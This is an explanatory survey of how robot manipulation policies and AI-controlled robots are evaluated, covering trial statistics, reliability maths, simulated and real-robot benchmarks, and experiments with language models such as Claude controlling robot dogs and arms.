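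Comparing two policies is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy. Many published improvements are smaller than 10 percentage points. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues checked claims to have beaten the previous best score on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, and could confirm statistical significance for only 19.8% of them. Many of the other improvements may be real, but papers often publish only an average score, which is too little information to tell.

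One way to save trials is *sequential testing*, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every trial and stops once there is enough. With ordinary statistics, repeated checking inflates the risk of a false alarm. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, avoid this with a running score $X$ that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with the old policy and one with the new, they update it:

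$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{old}}\,[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)],$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ controls the size of the bet on the new policy. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare the new policy better when $X$ reaches 20. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, eight straight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough, since $1.5^8$ is about 26. The actual method adjusts $\xi$ as results arrive.

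Snyder and colleagues applied this and similar methods to recorded results from an earlier robot study. With pass/fail scores, sequential testing would have saved 16% to 25% of the 500 hardware trials. Partial credit for completed subtasks raised the saving to about 45%, and to about 70% in simulation. The savings vary by task, and on one involving a bicycle rotor, none of the methods reached a decision within 50 trials per policy.

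*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extended sequential testing to rankings of several policies. Its method needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other methods with the same guarantee, but policies with similar performance still took many trials to separate. After 5,106 trials of seven policies, the method could not distinguish the best five.

*Factor-based testing* reduces the number of trials needed by choosing the conditions carefully. Liao and colleagues varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint across three tasks. They first ran all 2,331 feasible combinations on a real robot arm, then used the recorded results to simulate a smaller test. After 30 random trials, a statistical model predicted the robot's score in every untested condition, and the evaluator tried the condition expected to improve the model most. This method typically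 matched the accuracy of 100 random trials while using 20 to 40 fewer trials. The robot's performance depended most on the object's position and least on the table's height.

This approach would suit maintenance, where an evaluator could vary corrosion, access and lighting. But the evaluator can only vary factors that someone has thought to list. A robot could pass in every listed condition and still get stuck on a cabinet whose installers forgot to remove the transport bolts.

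These savings also apply mainly to comparisons and average scores. A claim of 99.9% reliability still needs 2,995 trials without a failure. An evaluator can stop that test at the first failure, which takes about 100 trials on average for a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, but a robot that passes must complete all 2,995.

Harder trials can provide stronger evidence for a narrower question. In Kaur's framework, the strength of the evidence depends on how differently a weak system and a strong one would perform. If an unskilled robot would fail a particular repair 90% of the time and a skilled one 10% of the time, a single success multiplies the odds that the robot is skilled by nine. This calculation requires good estimates of both failure rates, and it only helps separate skilled robots from unskilled ones. The evaluator still would not know whether a skilled robot is 99% or 99.9% reliable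 on ordinary work.

### Failures, repairs and availability

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count time instead of trials. *Mean time between failures*, $M$, is the average operating time from one failure to the next. *Mean time to repair*, $R$, is the average time from a failure until the equipment is back in service. For a plant owner this should include any wait for a spare part. *Availability* is the share of time that the equipment works:

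$$A = \frac{M}{M+R}.$$

A pump that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair has an availability of 99%. So does a pump that fails every 10 hours and takes six minutes to repair. Over 90 days, however, the first needs about two repairs and the second more than 200, so the same availability can involve very different amounts of maintenance. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

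Spare equipment can also hide slow repairs. If the first pump took 100 hours to repair, its availability would drop to 91%. But a site with two such pumps, either of which could carry the load, would still have cooling about 99% of the time if they fail and are repaired independently. An evaluator who recorded only whether the servers stayed cool would miss most of the difference between a ten-hour repair and a 100-hour one.

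Human help can hide failures in the same way. Arkhangelskiy therefore lists a robot version of the first measure, mean time between failures or assists, which counts the times a person had to help as well as the breakdowns.

To support a reliability claim, a single plant must run without a failure for much longer than the claimed time between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, with a mean time $M$ between them, the probability of none in time $T$ is $e^{-T/M}$. Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound on $M$ of about $T/3$, so 90 days without a failure supports a claim of only about 30 days between failures. Running 100 identical plants for 90 days without a failure would support a much larger figure, but it would not reveal parts that wear out in their second year.

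### How a plant decays without repair

A plant can keep going for a long time after maintenance stops. If a component fails at a constant rate and has a mean life $M$, the probability that it still works after time $t$ with no repair is

$$S(t) = e^{-t/M}.$$

If components have a mean life of 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, about 96% still work after 90 days, 84% after a year and 42% after five years. Seals and bearings wear out with age, so fewer of them fail early than this formula predicts and more fail later, which makes the results of a short run look even better.

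The effect on the whole plant depends on its design. A machine that needs all of 20 such components has a 42% chance of lasting 90 days and a 3% chance of lasting a year. Redundancy greatly improves the odds. The Grundfos installation described earlier has six pumps on duty and one on standby. If each pump had a mean life of 50,000 hours and nobody repaired anything, there would be a 97% chance that at least six still worked after 90 days. There would be a 74% chance that all seven did, in which case an AI system in charge of the site would never have had to repair a pump. A plant could therefore run successfully for 90 days because of redundancy alone, so a test needs a comparison with a similar plant that nobody maintains.

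Microsoft has run something close to that comparison plant. In spring 2018, it lowered a sealed data centre the size of a shipping container to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. Engineers could not enter it to replace broken parts, Fortune (2020) reported. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that six of the 855 submerged servers were lost, compared with eight of 135 in a parallel trial on land. TechRadar puts the underwater losses at eight of 855. On either count, more than 99% of the submerged servers survived.

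Microsoft's *Project Natick* puts the undersea failure rate at one-eighth of the rate on land. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few failures. On the first set of counts, a rough 95% interval for the land rate runs from 3 to 24 times the undersea rate, without accounting for all 855 servers sharing one vessel. Microsoft's team had expected a sealed container to help by keeping out oxygen, humidity and people who bump into things while replacing parts. If an AI system had been in charge of the vessel, the same record would have looked like two years of successful maintenance by that system.

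## Benchmarks in simulation

Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a simulator is the cheapest place to run them because the robot never wears out and the program resets the scene automatically. But a simulated pump can only behave in ways its programmers allowed for, so a simulated score is useful only if it predicts how a real robot would perform.

A task in a simulated benchmark has four parts. The *scene* contains the robot and a set of objects with fixed shapes, masses and friction, and a physics engine calculates how they move. The *instruction* describes what the policy should do, such as putting a bottle on a moving tray. The *success condition* specifies where the objects must end up, and the evaluator's program checks it using their exact positions, which the policy usually doesn't receive. The *time limit* sets how long an attempt can last.

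LIBERO, the benchmark for which Jiang and colleagues checked claims of record results, consists of household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Good policies now complete some groups of these tasks almost every time. *RoboLab* objects that LIBERO's training and test scenes are often nearly identical, so a policy can score well even if it can't handle a new scene.

### LIBERO-Industry

*LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) moves the LIBERO benchmark from the home to the production line. Its 216 tasks fall into three equal groups: taking parts off a moving conveyor and putting them in a fixed holder, loading parts into slots that move and stop, and transferring parts from one moving line to another. The conveyors run at 3 to 8 centimetres per second. The holder is an open tray in the easiest tasks, a groove in harder ones and a recess shaped like the part in the hardest.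 The benchmark uses 180 tasks for training and holds back 36 for testing.

The conveyor also determines the time limit. In one medium-difficulty unloading task, four parts arrive five seconds apart and the robot has to move three of them. The limit is

$$T = 1.5 + 3 \times 5 + 3 + 1.5 = 21 \text{ seconds}.$$

The terms are the wait for the first part, the three gaps between parts, an allowance for placing the last part, and a short buffer. The robot therefore has about seven seconds per part.

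An attempt succeeds only if every part is where it should be when time runs out. Two other measures give partial credit:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{parts moved into place}}{\text{parts to move}}, \qquad \text{occupancy} = \frac{\text{parts in place at the end}}{\text{all parts}}.$$

Five policies made 360 attempts each, ten on every held-out task, and none completed a task. Only π0.5, a successor to π0, moved any parts into place, and its transfer score was 0.4%. Occupancy scores ranged from 11% to 13%, but a robot that never moved would have scored 12.3% because some parts start in place. The four policies other than π0.5 scored slightly less than that, presumably because they knocked parts out of position.

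These zeros show that the five policies failed to transfer to new tasks. All had trained on the original LIBERO and none on the 180 conveyor tasks, so the result doesn't show what they could do after retraining.

Sung and colleagues turned original LIBERO tasks into industrial ones in stages to find out where π0.5 failed. The policy succeeded in 97% of attempts at the start, and in 44% once it had to move one object in a scene with trays and conveyors. With several objects, its success rate fell to 2% and then to zero. If three moves each had an independent 44% chance of success, all three would succeed about 8% of the time, so compounding errors alone don't explain the full drop. In more than half of the attempts with several objects, the arm failed to reach one of them.

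Speed may be part of the problem. In *RoboLab*, π0.5 took an average of 9 to 22 seconds, depending on the conditions, to put a banana and sometimes a cube into a bowl. That version of the policy was trained differently, but the result suggests that seven seconds per part is a demanding limit.

Sung and colleagues used a physical arm to test the effect of retraining. In each trial, the arm had to move three toys from a conveyor to an open tray. They trained two copies of π0.5 on the same 95 real demonstrations, adding simulated demonstrations from LIBERO for one copy and from LIBERO-Industry for the other. With the conveyor at 3 centimetres per second, the LIBERO-Industry copy placed 25 of 72 toys and the LIBERO copy placed 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 5 centimetres per second, they placed 17 and 3 respectively, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

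Practice on simulated conveyors therefore seems to help with a real one, although the better copy also trained on about twice as many frames of simulated data. Even that copy failed to place about two-thirds of the toys at the lower speed, even though an open tray is the easiest of the three holders.

### RoboLab, X2Real and ARIAC

*RoboLab* has 120 household pick-and-place tasks. All five policies in its main test had learned the robot's movements from real-world recordings, and none had trained in the simulator. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 28% of attempts overall and 13.5% on the most complex tasks. It earned 44% of the available partial credit on those complex tasks, so it often completed part of a task before failing.

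Vaguer instructions cut π0.5's overall success rate from 28% to 15%. Most policies also did worse as the table became more cluttered. On two simple tasks, changes in lighting made little difference to π0.5, but it succeeded only 60% of the time when the evaluators shifted the camera on the robot's wrist. In a plant, a knock against a cabinet door could also shift the camera.

The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes 44 tasks, some of which need two arms, tools or a mobile base. It comes from X Square Robot, a company that makes robots and policies. Policies learn from demonstrations in a plain green booth. Evaluators then test them in familiar conditions and in unfamiliar ones, where the background, objects or layout may change. The best policy, X Square Robot's own, succeeded in 54% of attempts at the tabletop tasks in familiar conditions and 34% in unfamiliar ones. Some tasks required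 it to remember earlier events, as a robot must to know whether it has already vented a pipe. On those tasks, its success rate fell from 52% in familiar conditions to 20% in unfamiliar ones.

The drop was even larger for a mobile robot that had to fetch an object and put it somewhere else. The same company's policy fell from 58% to 5% when only the background and the look of the table changed. A robot that moved from one plant to another would face at least that much change.

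X2Real also contains two tasks that resemble small parts of a repair, one with a screw and one plugging in a charger. All four robot policies failed every attempt at both. X Square Robot then tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which controlled the arms by sending target positions. It got much further with the charger, with a partial score of 74 out of 100 compared with 20 for the best robot policy. Its overall success rate in unfamiliar conditions was 36%, about the same as the best policy's 34%.

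However, Astra took more than 30 seconds to make each decision, and the simulator paused while it did. That delay may be harmless when the robot is working on a stationary clamp, but parts on a conveyor would already have moved past.

Since 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a more factory-like test, the Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC). According to *ARIAC 2025 Registration Open*, the 2025 contest took place in a simulated factory for electric-car batteries. Robots had to inspect cells, test their voltage, and assemble and weld them into modules while equipment malfunctioned and production priorities changed. In the first contest, the surprises included failing suction grippers and faulty parts.

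ARIAC's entrants write their own control software for the contest, so a good result depends on the engineers' preparation as well as on how well the robot adapts. Four teams completed the 2024 finals. NIST's *ARIAC Results* ranks teams on performance, efficiency, cost and the opinions of three judges, but it gives no scores, so readers can't tell what share of the malfunctions the winner handled.

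### Agreement with real robots

Researchers usually use correlation to measure how well simulated scores agree with real ones. The correlation equals 1 when the two rise together in a straight line, so a simulator can have a correlation of 1 and still give every policy a score 10 points too low.

Developers who check their own simulators against real trials tend to find good agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts what happens after each movement. For eight policies, its scores correlated at 0.99 with RoboArena, a ranking based on real trials, and the simulated test took 100 hours of AI chip time. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *PolaRiS* (2025) found strong agreement using six pairs of matching real and simulated scenes.

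*RoboLab* ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, although the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.68. A random ordering of four policies would match one time in 24, so this is encouraging but fairly weak evidence.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators and found weaker agreement. It tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, in simulation and on a real arm. The average correlations between simulated and real results were 0.79, 0.73 and 0.40 for the three simulators. When the researchers changed the lighting or blurred the image, one simulator's ranking of the policies had no correlation with the real ranking. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each policy had only five real attempts per task and type of change. A little extra training in the best simulator raised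 its correlation from 0.79 to 0.88, probably because its unfamiliar look no longer hurt the policies' performance.

These studies ask whether a simulator can tell good policies from bad ones. X Square Robot asked whether it can tell easy tasks from hard ones, using one policy trained only on real demonstrations. On five ordinary tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. Adding three tasks that needed more precision cut it to 0.74. (The company's headline figure of 0.84 uses partial scores.)

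The gap between simulation and reality was widest when the robot had to put a pair of glasses on a shelf. It succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. If it fumbled the first placement in the simulator, the legs of the glasses could fold, and the robot couldn't recover. On an easier task with a spoon, it succeeded in all of the real attempts and 80% of the simulated ones. Those rates leave out much of the difference, because the robot often needed many tries to pick up the spoon in the simulator.

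*DREAM* (2026) found a similar bias with three policies on two tasks. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points lower than real ones, with one exception, but the policies ranked in the same order.

A simulator that ranks policies correctly helps a developer choose the best one, but it can't support a claim of 99.9% reliability if its scores are off by 10 points, however many trials it runs. A simulated failure isn't strong evidence that a robot can't do a task. An evaluator who had only the simulated result for the glasses would have concluded that the robot couldn't do a task it usually completes. A simulator could also overstate the ability of a policy trained in it, because the policy might learn to exploit quirks that real equipment doesn't have.

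### What the simulators leave out

Agreement was worst on precise tasks, which are common in repair work. *RoboLab* leaves out cables, cloth and other flexible objects, and has few tasks that depend on careful force control or complicated friction. X Square Robot has validated its default simulation mode only for rigid objects.

LIBERO-Industry leaves out some of the hardest physics. Its software sets each part's speed to match the conveyor instead of relying on friction to carry it, and locks a part into a moving slot once the two line up. The holders also leave a centimetre of clearance, whereas Sung and colleagues note that conventional industrial robots can typically repeat a movement to within a millimetre. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a robot could start a thread or seat a seal.

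None of the published descriptions of these four benchmarks mentions worn machinery, dirt or seized fasteners. Simulating how a rusted bolt behaves is much harder than drawing the rust, because the torque needed to free the bolt and the chance of its head breaking off both depend on the bolt's history. Without measurements from real plants, programmers would have to guess both values.

Most of the maintenance job is also missing. None of the four requires a robot to diagnose a fault in plant equipment, isolate the equipment from power and pressure, remove a worn part that is bolted in place, test the repair or return the equipment to service. ARIAC includes fault detection, but the robots look for faults in battery cells rather than plant equipment. X2Real's doors and drawers test access to equipment only in a very simple form. The task closest to replacing a part is in RoCo Challenge's *Onsite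 Experiments*, the rules for a robotic assembly contest. The robot has to notice that one gear is too large, lift it off and fit the right one, but it doesn't have to undo any bolts first.

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Isolation mostly means doing things in the right order, and X2Real already represents each task as a graph in which some subtasks must come before others. A developer could add valves, a lock and a voltmeter, then fail any robot that opened the pipe before checking that the power was off and the pressure gone. This would test whether a policy follows a safe procedure, but testing whether the robot can loosen the pipe would require a real one.

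## Benchmarks on real robots

Testing on a real robot removes doubts about the simulated physics but adds a lot of work. Someone has to put every object back between attempts, and the arms, cameras and lights can shift a little from one day to the next. Real-robot benchmarks are therefore small, and much of the design effort goes into testing every policy under the same conditions.

### How a trial works

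RoboDojo, which a group of universities released in July 2026, has one of the more careful setups (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It uses a white table 1.2 metres square inside a frame. Black curtains block outside light, three fixed lamps light the table, and custom parts hold the arms and the head camera in the same relative positions. The designs are public, so other laboratories can build copies.

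Before each trial, a person arranges the objects to match a photograph of the intended layout, which a screen shows as a transparent layer over the live camera picture. This takes 14 seconds on average with five objects. The policy then runs until it finishes, runs out of time or does something dangerous enough for the person to press a stop button. The time limit is 1.5 times the length of a slow human demonstration (the 90th percentile), so a policy that is correct but several times slower than a person still fails.

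Three people score each video separately without knowing which policy they are watching, and give partial credit for completed steps. Developers can see the public layouts and might tune a policy to them. To catch this, Chen and colleagues also run each policy submitted to the official ranking on hidden layouts, and reject it if its success rate there differs significantly from its rate on the public ones.

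Each policy gets ten trials on each of 18 tasks, or 180 in total. With π0.5, these took 202 minutes. When Chen and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times with three policies, each policy's overall success rate varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. Results on single tasks varied much more. For example, π0.5's success rate at putting objects in a safe had a standard deviation of 23 points.

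### Policies and people on the same robot

RoboDojo has six tasks for each of three two-armed robots. Most are household tasks, such as stacking bowls and hanging up mugs, but a few resemble small pieces of repair work. The ten policies had trained on 100 human demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same type of robot, so they didn't need to apply what they had learned to new tasks.

Even so, the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in only 12.8% of trials, and the worst never succeeded. Skilled teleoperators using the same robots succeeded every time. They each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training demonstrations.

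| Task | Best of the ten policies | Teleoperators |
|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 70% | 100% |
| Stand bottles upright | 50% | 100% |
| Put objects in a safe and close it | 20% | 100% |
| Insert test tubes into a rack | 10% | 100% |
| Take apart a LEGO structure | 10% | 100% |
| Put the cap on a pen | 0% | 100% |
| Plug in a charger and connect its cable | 0% | 100% |
| All 18 tasks | 12.8% | 100% |

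The policies often completed part of a task. π0.5 earned 22.9% of the available credit overall, almost twice its success rate. The charger task was an exception, as no policy earned any credit on it in a combined 100 trials.

If a person can do a task by controlling a robot, the robot's arms and grippers are good enough for that task. If a policy fails with the same arms and grippers, the cause must be either its control of the robot or the information it receives. An operator standing beside the table can see the scene from angles that the robot's cameras miss, so an evaluator could separate poor control from poor sensing by having the operator work only from the camera images.

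A teleoperator's failure is harder to interpret, because the controls might have caused it. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, expert operators using virtual-reality controllers succeeded 76% of the time, and 64% on tasks that needed precision. The controls are one of several possible causes of the gap from 100%, because the experts on the real robots steered with a matching pair of arms, but they also did different tasks.

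The perfect scores support Cotra's argument that the main shortage is of AI that can control robots well, but only for light work on a table, where demonstrations lasted 36 seconds on average. The scores don't show whether a robot's motors will wear out too quickly, as Lee worries, and the test didn't include freeing a seized clamp.

All ten policies were also specialised robot models. They did not include GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that got much further than robot policies with X2Real's simulated charger.

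### How fast the robot works

PhAIL, the bin-picking benchmark, measures speed as well as success rate. According to Positronic Robotics' *Is Physical AI Ready?* (2026), moving items from one container to another is among the most common tasks in logistics and industrial automation. In *introducing phail*, the company argues that this task is worth testing because businesses can't learn from benchmarks of household chores how much work a robot gets through or how consistently it does it.

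The items are wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. Software chooses at random which policy runs next, and the person beside the robot doesn't know which one it is. That person may only trigger a safety stop. In another 396 runs, people steered the same arm, which gives a reference for speed:

$$\text{relative speed} = \frac{\text{average time per item with a teleoperator}}{\text{average time per item with the policy}}.$$

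Each item's time is capped at 240 seconds in the average, and an item that the policy permanently loses counts as 240, so both slowness and failures lower the score. Arkhangelskiy found that teleoperators averaged 10.5 seconds per item and the two best policies about 77, so the policies worked at about 14% of the teleoperators' speed.

Arkhangelskiy also gives a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, presumably for someone using their own hands. On those figures, a person operating the robot takes about four times as long as that, and a policy takes about seven times as long as the person operating the robot. The robot's body, or the equipment for steering it, therefore limits speed even where it doesn't limit success.

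The best policy depends on the measure. π0.5 had the highest relative speed, NVIDIA's GR00T moved the most items within 30 seconds, and ACT was the most likely to beat a teleoperator's time on a single item. The operator had to stop 2% to 19% of runs for safety, depending on the policy, and an unattended plant would have no one to do this.

### Gearboxes and production lines

More than 60 teams entered the RoCo Challenge, the assembly contest with the wrongly fitted gear. On the real robot, finalists had to fit three gears onto pins, complete a half-finished set, and replace a gear that was too large. *RoCo Challenge at AAAI 2026* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner scored 0.344 out of 1 on the real robot and that three of the top six teams scored zero. One of those three had the highest simulation score of the six.

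Finalists had only several hours to get their policies working on the real robot, so the zero scores partly reflect a lack of preparation time. The robot was probably physically capable of the tasks, since the organisers had recorded more than 300 demonstrations of them by teleoperation on the same hardware.

The winning team scored 0.625 at replacing the wrong gear but only 0.111 at fitting three gears from scratch. It had trained its policy on recoveries from mistakes, and had also changed how training penalised errors. Developers often penalise the square of the error $e$, so training adjusts the policy in proportion to $e$, and the adjustments shrink as the arm approaches its target. The team found that this produced a "lazy" robot that stopped correcting itself when it was close but not yet aligned. Penalising the absolute error $|e|$ keeps the adjustments the same size, however small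 the error.

Lejoin Intelligence's *KUAVO-VLA-1.0* gives results for a wider range of industrial work. The developer tested its own policy on a humanoid robot called Kuavo. Twenty of the 25 tasks come from production lines, and the other five from a public collection. Each policy had 15 trials per task.

The company trained an existing general model on 680 hours of demonstrations covering 100 industrial tasks, then trained a separate copy for each task in the test. These copies succeeded in 48.3% of trials, compared with 16.3% for copies of the original model that had received only the task-specific training. The comparison somewhat favors the company's model, because the test's 20 industrial tasks were among the 100. On the five test tasks that weren't, the success rates were 43% and 25%, a difference that could be due to chance.

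Results varied widely by type of work:

| Type of industrial task | Number of tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | 1 | 87% |
| Picking and placing | 10 | 62% |
| Sorting | 5 | 40% |
| Packaging | 2 | 37% |
| Assembly and insertion | 2 | 7% |

The robot moved shock-absorber blocks from a conveyor to a shelf without a failure in 15 trials, which supports a claim of at least about 82% reliability on that task. But none of the four policies tested, including Kuavo's, ever completed the task of inserting columns into rings. Kuavo's policy earned 51% of the available credit, roughly what it would get for picking up every part and joining none of them. It usually reached a plausible position but then failed because of a small misalignment.

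The task most like replacing a worn part was changing a paper-towel roll. The robot had to remove the old roll, discard it, pick up a new one and install it. None of the four policies completed the task, although Kuavo's policy earned about half the credit.

In one task the robot had to scan a QR code. Scanning doesn't change how the scene looks, so in some trials the robot couldn't detect that it had finished and kept scanning, a failure unrelated to dexterity. Lejoin Intelligence itself concludes that the policy is well short of what an unattended production line would need.

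### Task boards and disaster robots

NIST, which runs the ARIAC contest, instead makes results comparable by standardising the parts and letting each laboratory bring its own robot. Its assembly task boards are panels that hold pegs, gears, threaded fasteners and electrical connectors, and some versions have belts or cables. They cover more of the hand skills used in repair than RoboDojo or the Kuavo tasks do. Arkhangelskiy notes that the boards standardise the scoring, but not how many trials a laboratory should run or how to tell whether a difference between two robots is real. As with ARIAC, a good score can also reflect an engineer's preparation for a particular board.

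The DARPA Robotics Challenge tested robots in a setting more like an industrial plant. DARPA, the US military's research agency, created it after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when radiation kept workers away from equipment they needed to operate. At the finals in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour to complete eight tasks with a robot, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting through a wall with a power tool. Three teams completed all eight.

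People controlled those robots from out of sight, over a connection that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. The robots handled some movements themselves, but the operators made most of the decisions. The finals therefore showed that robot hardware could already turn a valve more than a decade ago, but they give little evidence that an AI system could manage the job.

Later contests tested parts of the problem separately. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, robots explored tunnels and looked for objects with one human supervisor per team, but did no repair work. In the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, which ended in 2022, operators had to use a remotely controlled robot to undo a bolt with a power drill. Robots now navigate more independently, but the contests with the most realistic manual work still rely on operators.

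### Which maintenance operations have a test

Several of the hand skills in a pump change now have some kind of real-robot test, although mostly with small, clean objects.

| Operation | Test on a real robot | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | RoboDojo's test tubes; Kuavo's columns and rings | 10%; 0% |
| Fastening | NIST task boards | Not part of the policy tests above |
| Cable handling | RoboDojo's charger and cable; NIST task boards | 0% on the charger |
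| Turning a valve | DARPA Robotics Challenge | Success with remote operators |
| Disassembly | RoboDojo's LEGO structure; the RoCo gear replacement | 10%; 0.625 out of 1 |
| Replacing a used part | Kuavo's paper-towel roll | 0% |

Fastening is a notable gap. RoboDojo includes a task with screws and nuts, but only in simulation.

Researchers have also studied disassembly outside these benchmarks. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Selective Robotic Disassembly* (2025) trained two policies to remove memory modules and processors from desktop computers. One policy used a single side camera. It moved towards the part correctly but lost track of it once it was out of view, and it couldn't detect whether the gripper was holding a module. The other policy also used a wrist camera and readings of the robot's own position, and did better with the memory modules. *SELF-VLA* (Liu, Tian and colleagues,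 2026) outperformed standard policies on two disassembly tasks by adding explicit disassembly skills.

None of these tests covers isolating a machine, draining it, freeing a seized bolt, aligning a pump with its motor or checking for leaks under pressure. Cost is probably one reason. *PACER* (2026) lists varied products, scarce demonstrations and costly real-world evaluation among the ways disassembly differs from ordinary tabletop tasks. Even *WorkBenchMark* (2026), a LEGO assembly benchmark for a manufacturing contest, is scored in simulation, although its developers also ran their method on a real arm.

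### What controlled conditions leave out

The designers of these benchmarks have good reason to keep conditions fixed. Chen and colleagues point out that lighting, camera position, the table surface and small errors in resetting the scene can all affect a result. In PhAIL, results changed by 22 points after a camera and a bin swapped places. Without tight control, an evaluator comparing two policies might mistake a difference in conditions for a difference in performance.

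Lejoin Intelligence argues instead that a production line is itself a controlled setting, so a developer can train for one robot in one kind of place and get a higher success rate in return. The argument is reasonable for production but less so for repair.

The tidy scenes probably raise the policies' scores considerably. Chen and colleagues changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects in RoboDojo's simulated tasks. π0.5's average score fell from 20.9 to 5.8 out of 100, and the policy with the highest score in the standard scenes fell from 22.0 to 1.6. A plant room would bring similar changes, along with dirt and wear.

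Resets hide another difficulty, because a dropped test tube affects only one trial. In RoboDojo, a person restores the scene before each of the 180 trials. A fairer test of unattended work would give the robot a series of jobs without resets and count how many it finished before getting stuck. PhAIL is a small step towards this, because the robot moves many items in each run and lost items count as permanent failures.

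These omissions make success in the laboratory weak evidence of competence in a plant. Failure is more informative about the particular policy, since one that can't plug in a charger under fixed lights is unlikely to manage it inside a dim cabinet. But it isn't good evidence that AI in general can't do the task. Arkhangelskiy deliberately used each model's default training settings and warns that tuning them could change the rankings. Kuavo's success rate tripled after more relevant training, on the same robot and with the same underlying model, so an evaluator who had tested only the original version would have badly underestimated what the robot could do. Teleoperators never failed on RoboDojo's tasks, so better AI and sensing could in principle match them without any change to the arms.

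## Experiments with language models controlling robots

RoboDojo's ten policies learned from demonstrations how to move robots. A general-purpose language model has not had that training, but it can still control a robot by writing a program, choosing each movement, or sending instructions to a policy already trained to move the robot. The same model can perform well or very poorly depending on which of these methods the evaluator allows.

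### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much the company's language model, Claude, helps people who know little about robots. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams, gave each team a robot dog, and let only one team use Claude. Over one day, each team had to make its dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then through a program it wrote, and finally with nobody steering.

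The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot dog and its sensors, because there was a lot of online advice and some of it was wrong. The team without Claude dismissed the easiest method after reading a false claim about it, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. After connecting, this team was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the dog's position. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

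This is modest evidence for claim 1, that AI helps unskilled people operate robots. There were only two teams, so one misleading web page could account for much of the gap. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less familiar with AI.

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 in place of the teams. Before the first phase, Anthropic had tested whether the older Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, and it got stuck connecting to the robot dog. Over three runs, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

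A researcher still plugged the laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. Strictly, the approvals count as interventions, but they required no robotics skill, so they don't explain the model's speed.

Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball to push it back, but controlled the pushes too poorly to get it there. People using the handheld controller could do this after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot itself was capable of the task.

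The large speed-up therefore applies to software work, such as finding the right way to connect and reading the sensors. The robot dog came with a controller that could already make it walk. The equivalent in the data centre would be getting a new robot online and its cameras working, before it handled any clamps.

### Four control interfaces

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared control interfaces more systematically, using twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since superseded all of these, so the scores are better evidence about interfaces than about what AI can do now.

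| Control interface | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each motor force or hand movement |
| Programmatic control | Writes a program that turns sensor readings into commands |
| Training | Designs and trains a new policy, which learns by trial and error |
| Policy control | Instructs or overrules a policy that someone else trained |

The robots were mostly simulated. They included a dog with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29, a fixed arm with seven, and simple machines such as a pendulum that the model had to balance. Most combinations of model and test had 35 trials.

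A composite score, which averages results across robots and tasks but excludes navigation, ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Newer models did better overall, but the score gives little indication of which jobs they could do. It combines results from pendulums and humanoids and counts partial progress as well as full success, so 0.389 does not mean that Mythos Preview succeeded at 39% of the tasks.

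The humanoid was the hardest robot, and no model got it up from the floor. Several models wrote programs that kept the robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance. But when the dog could start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

For the legged robots and simple machines, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model generated its next command. Controlling the legs directly in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so a real robot would have fallen over while waiting. These results therefore estimate what the models could do if they ran hundreds of times faster. The simulator did not pause for the arm, which can safely stay still between commands.

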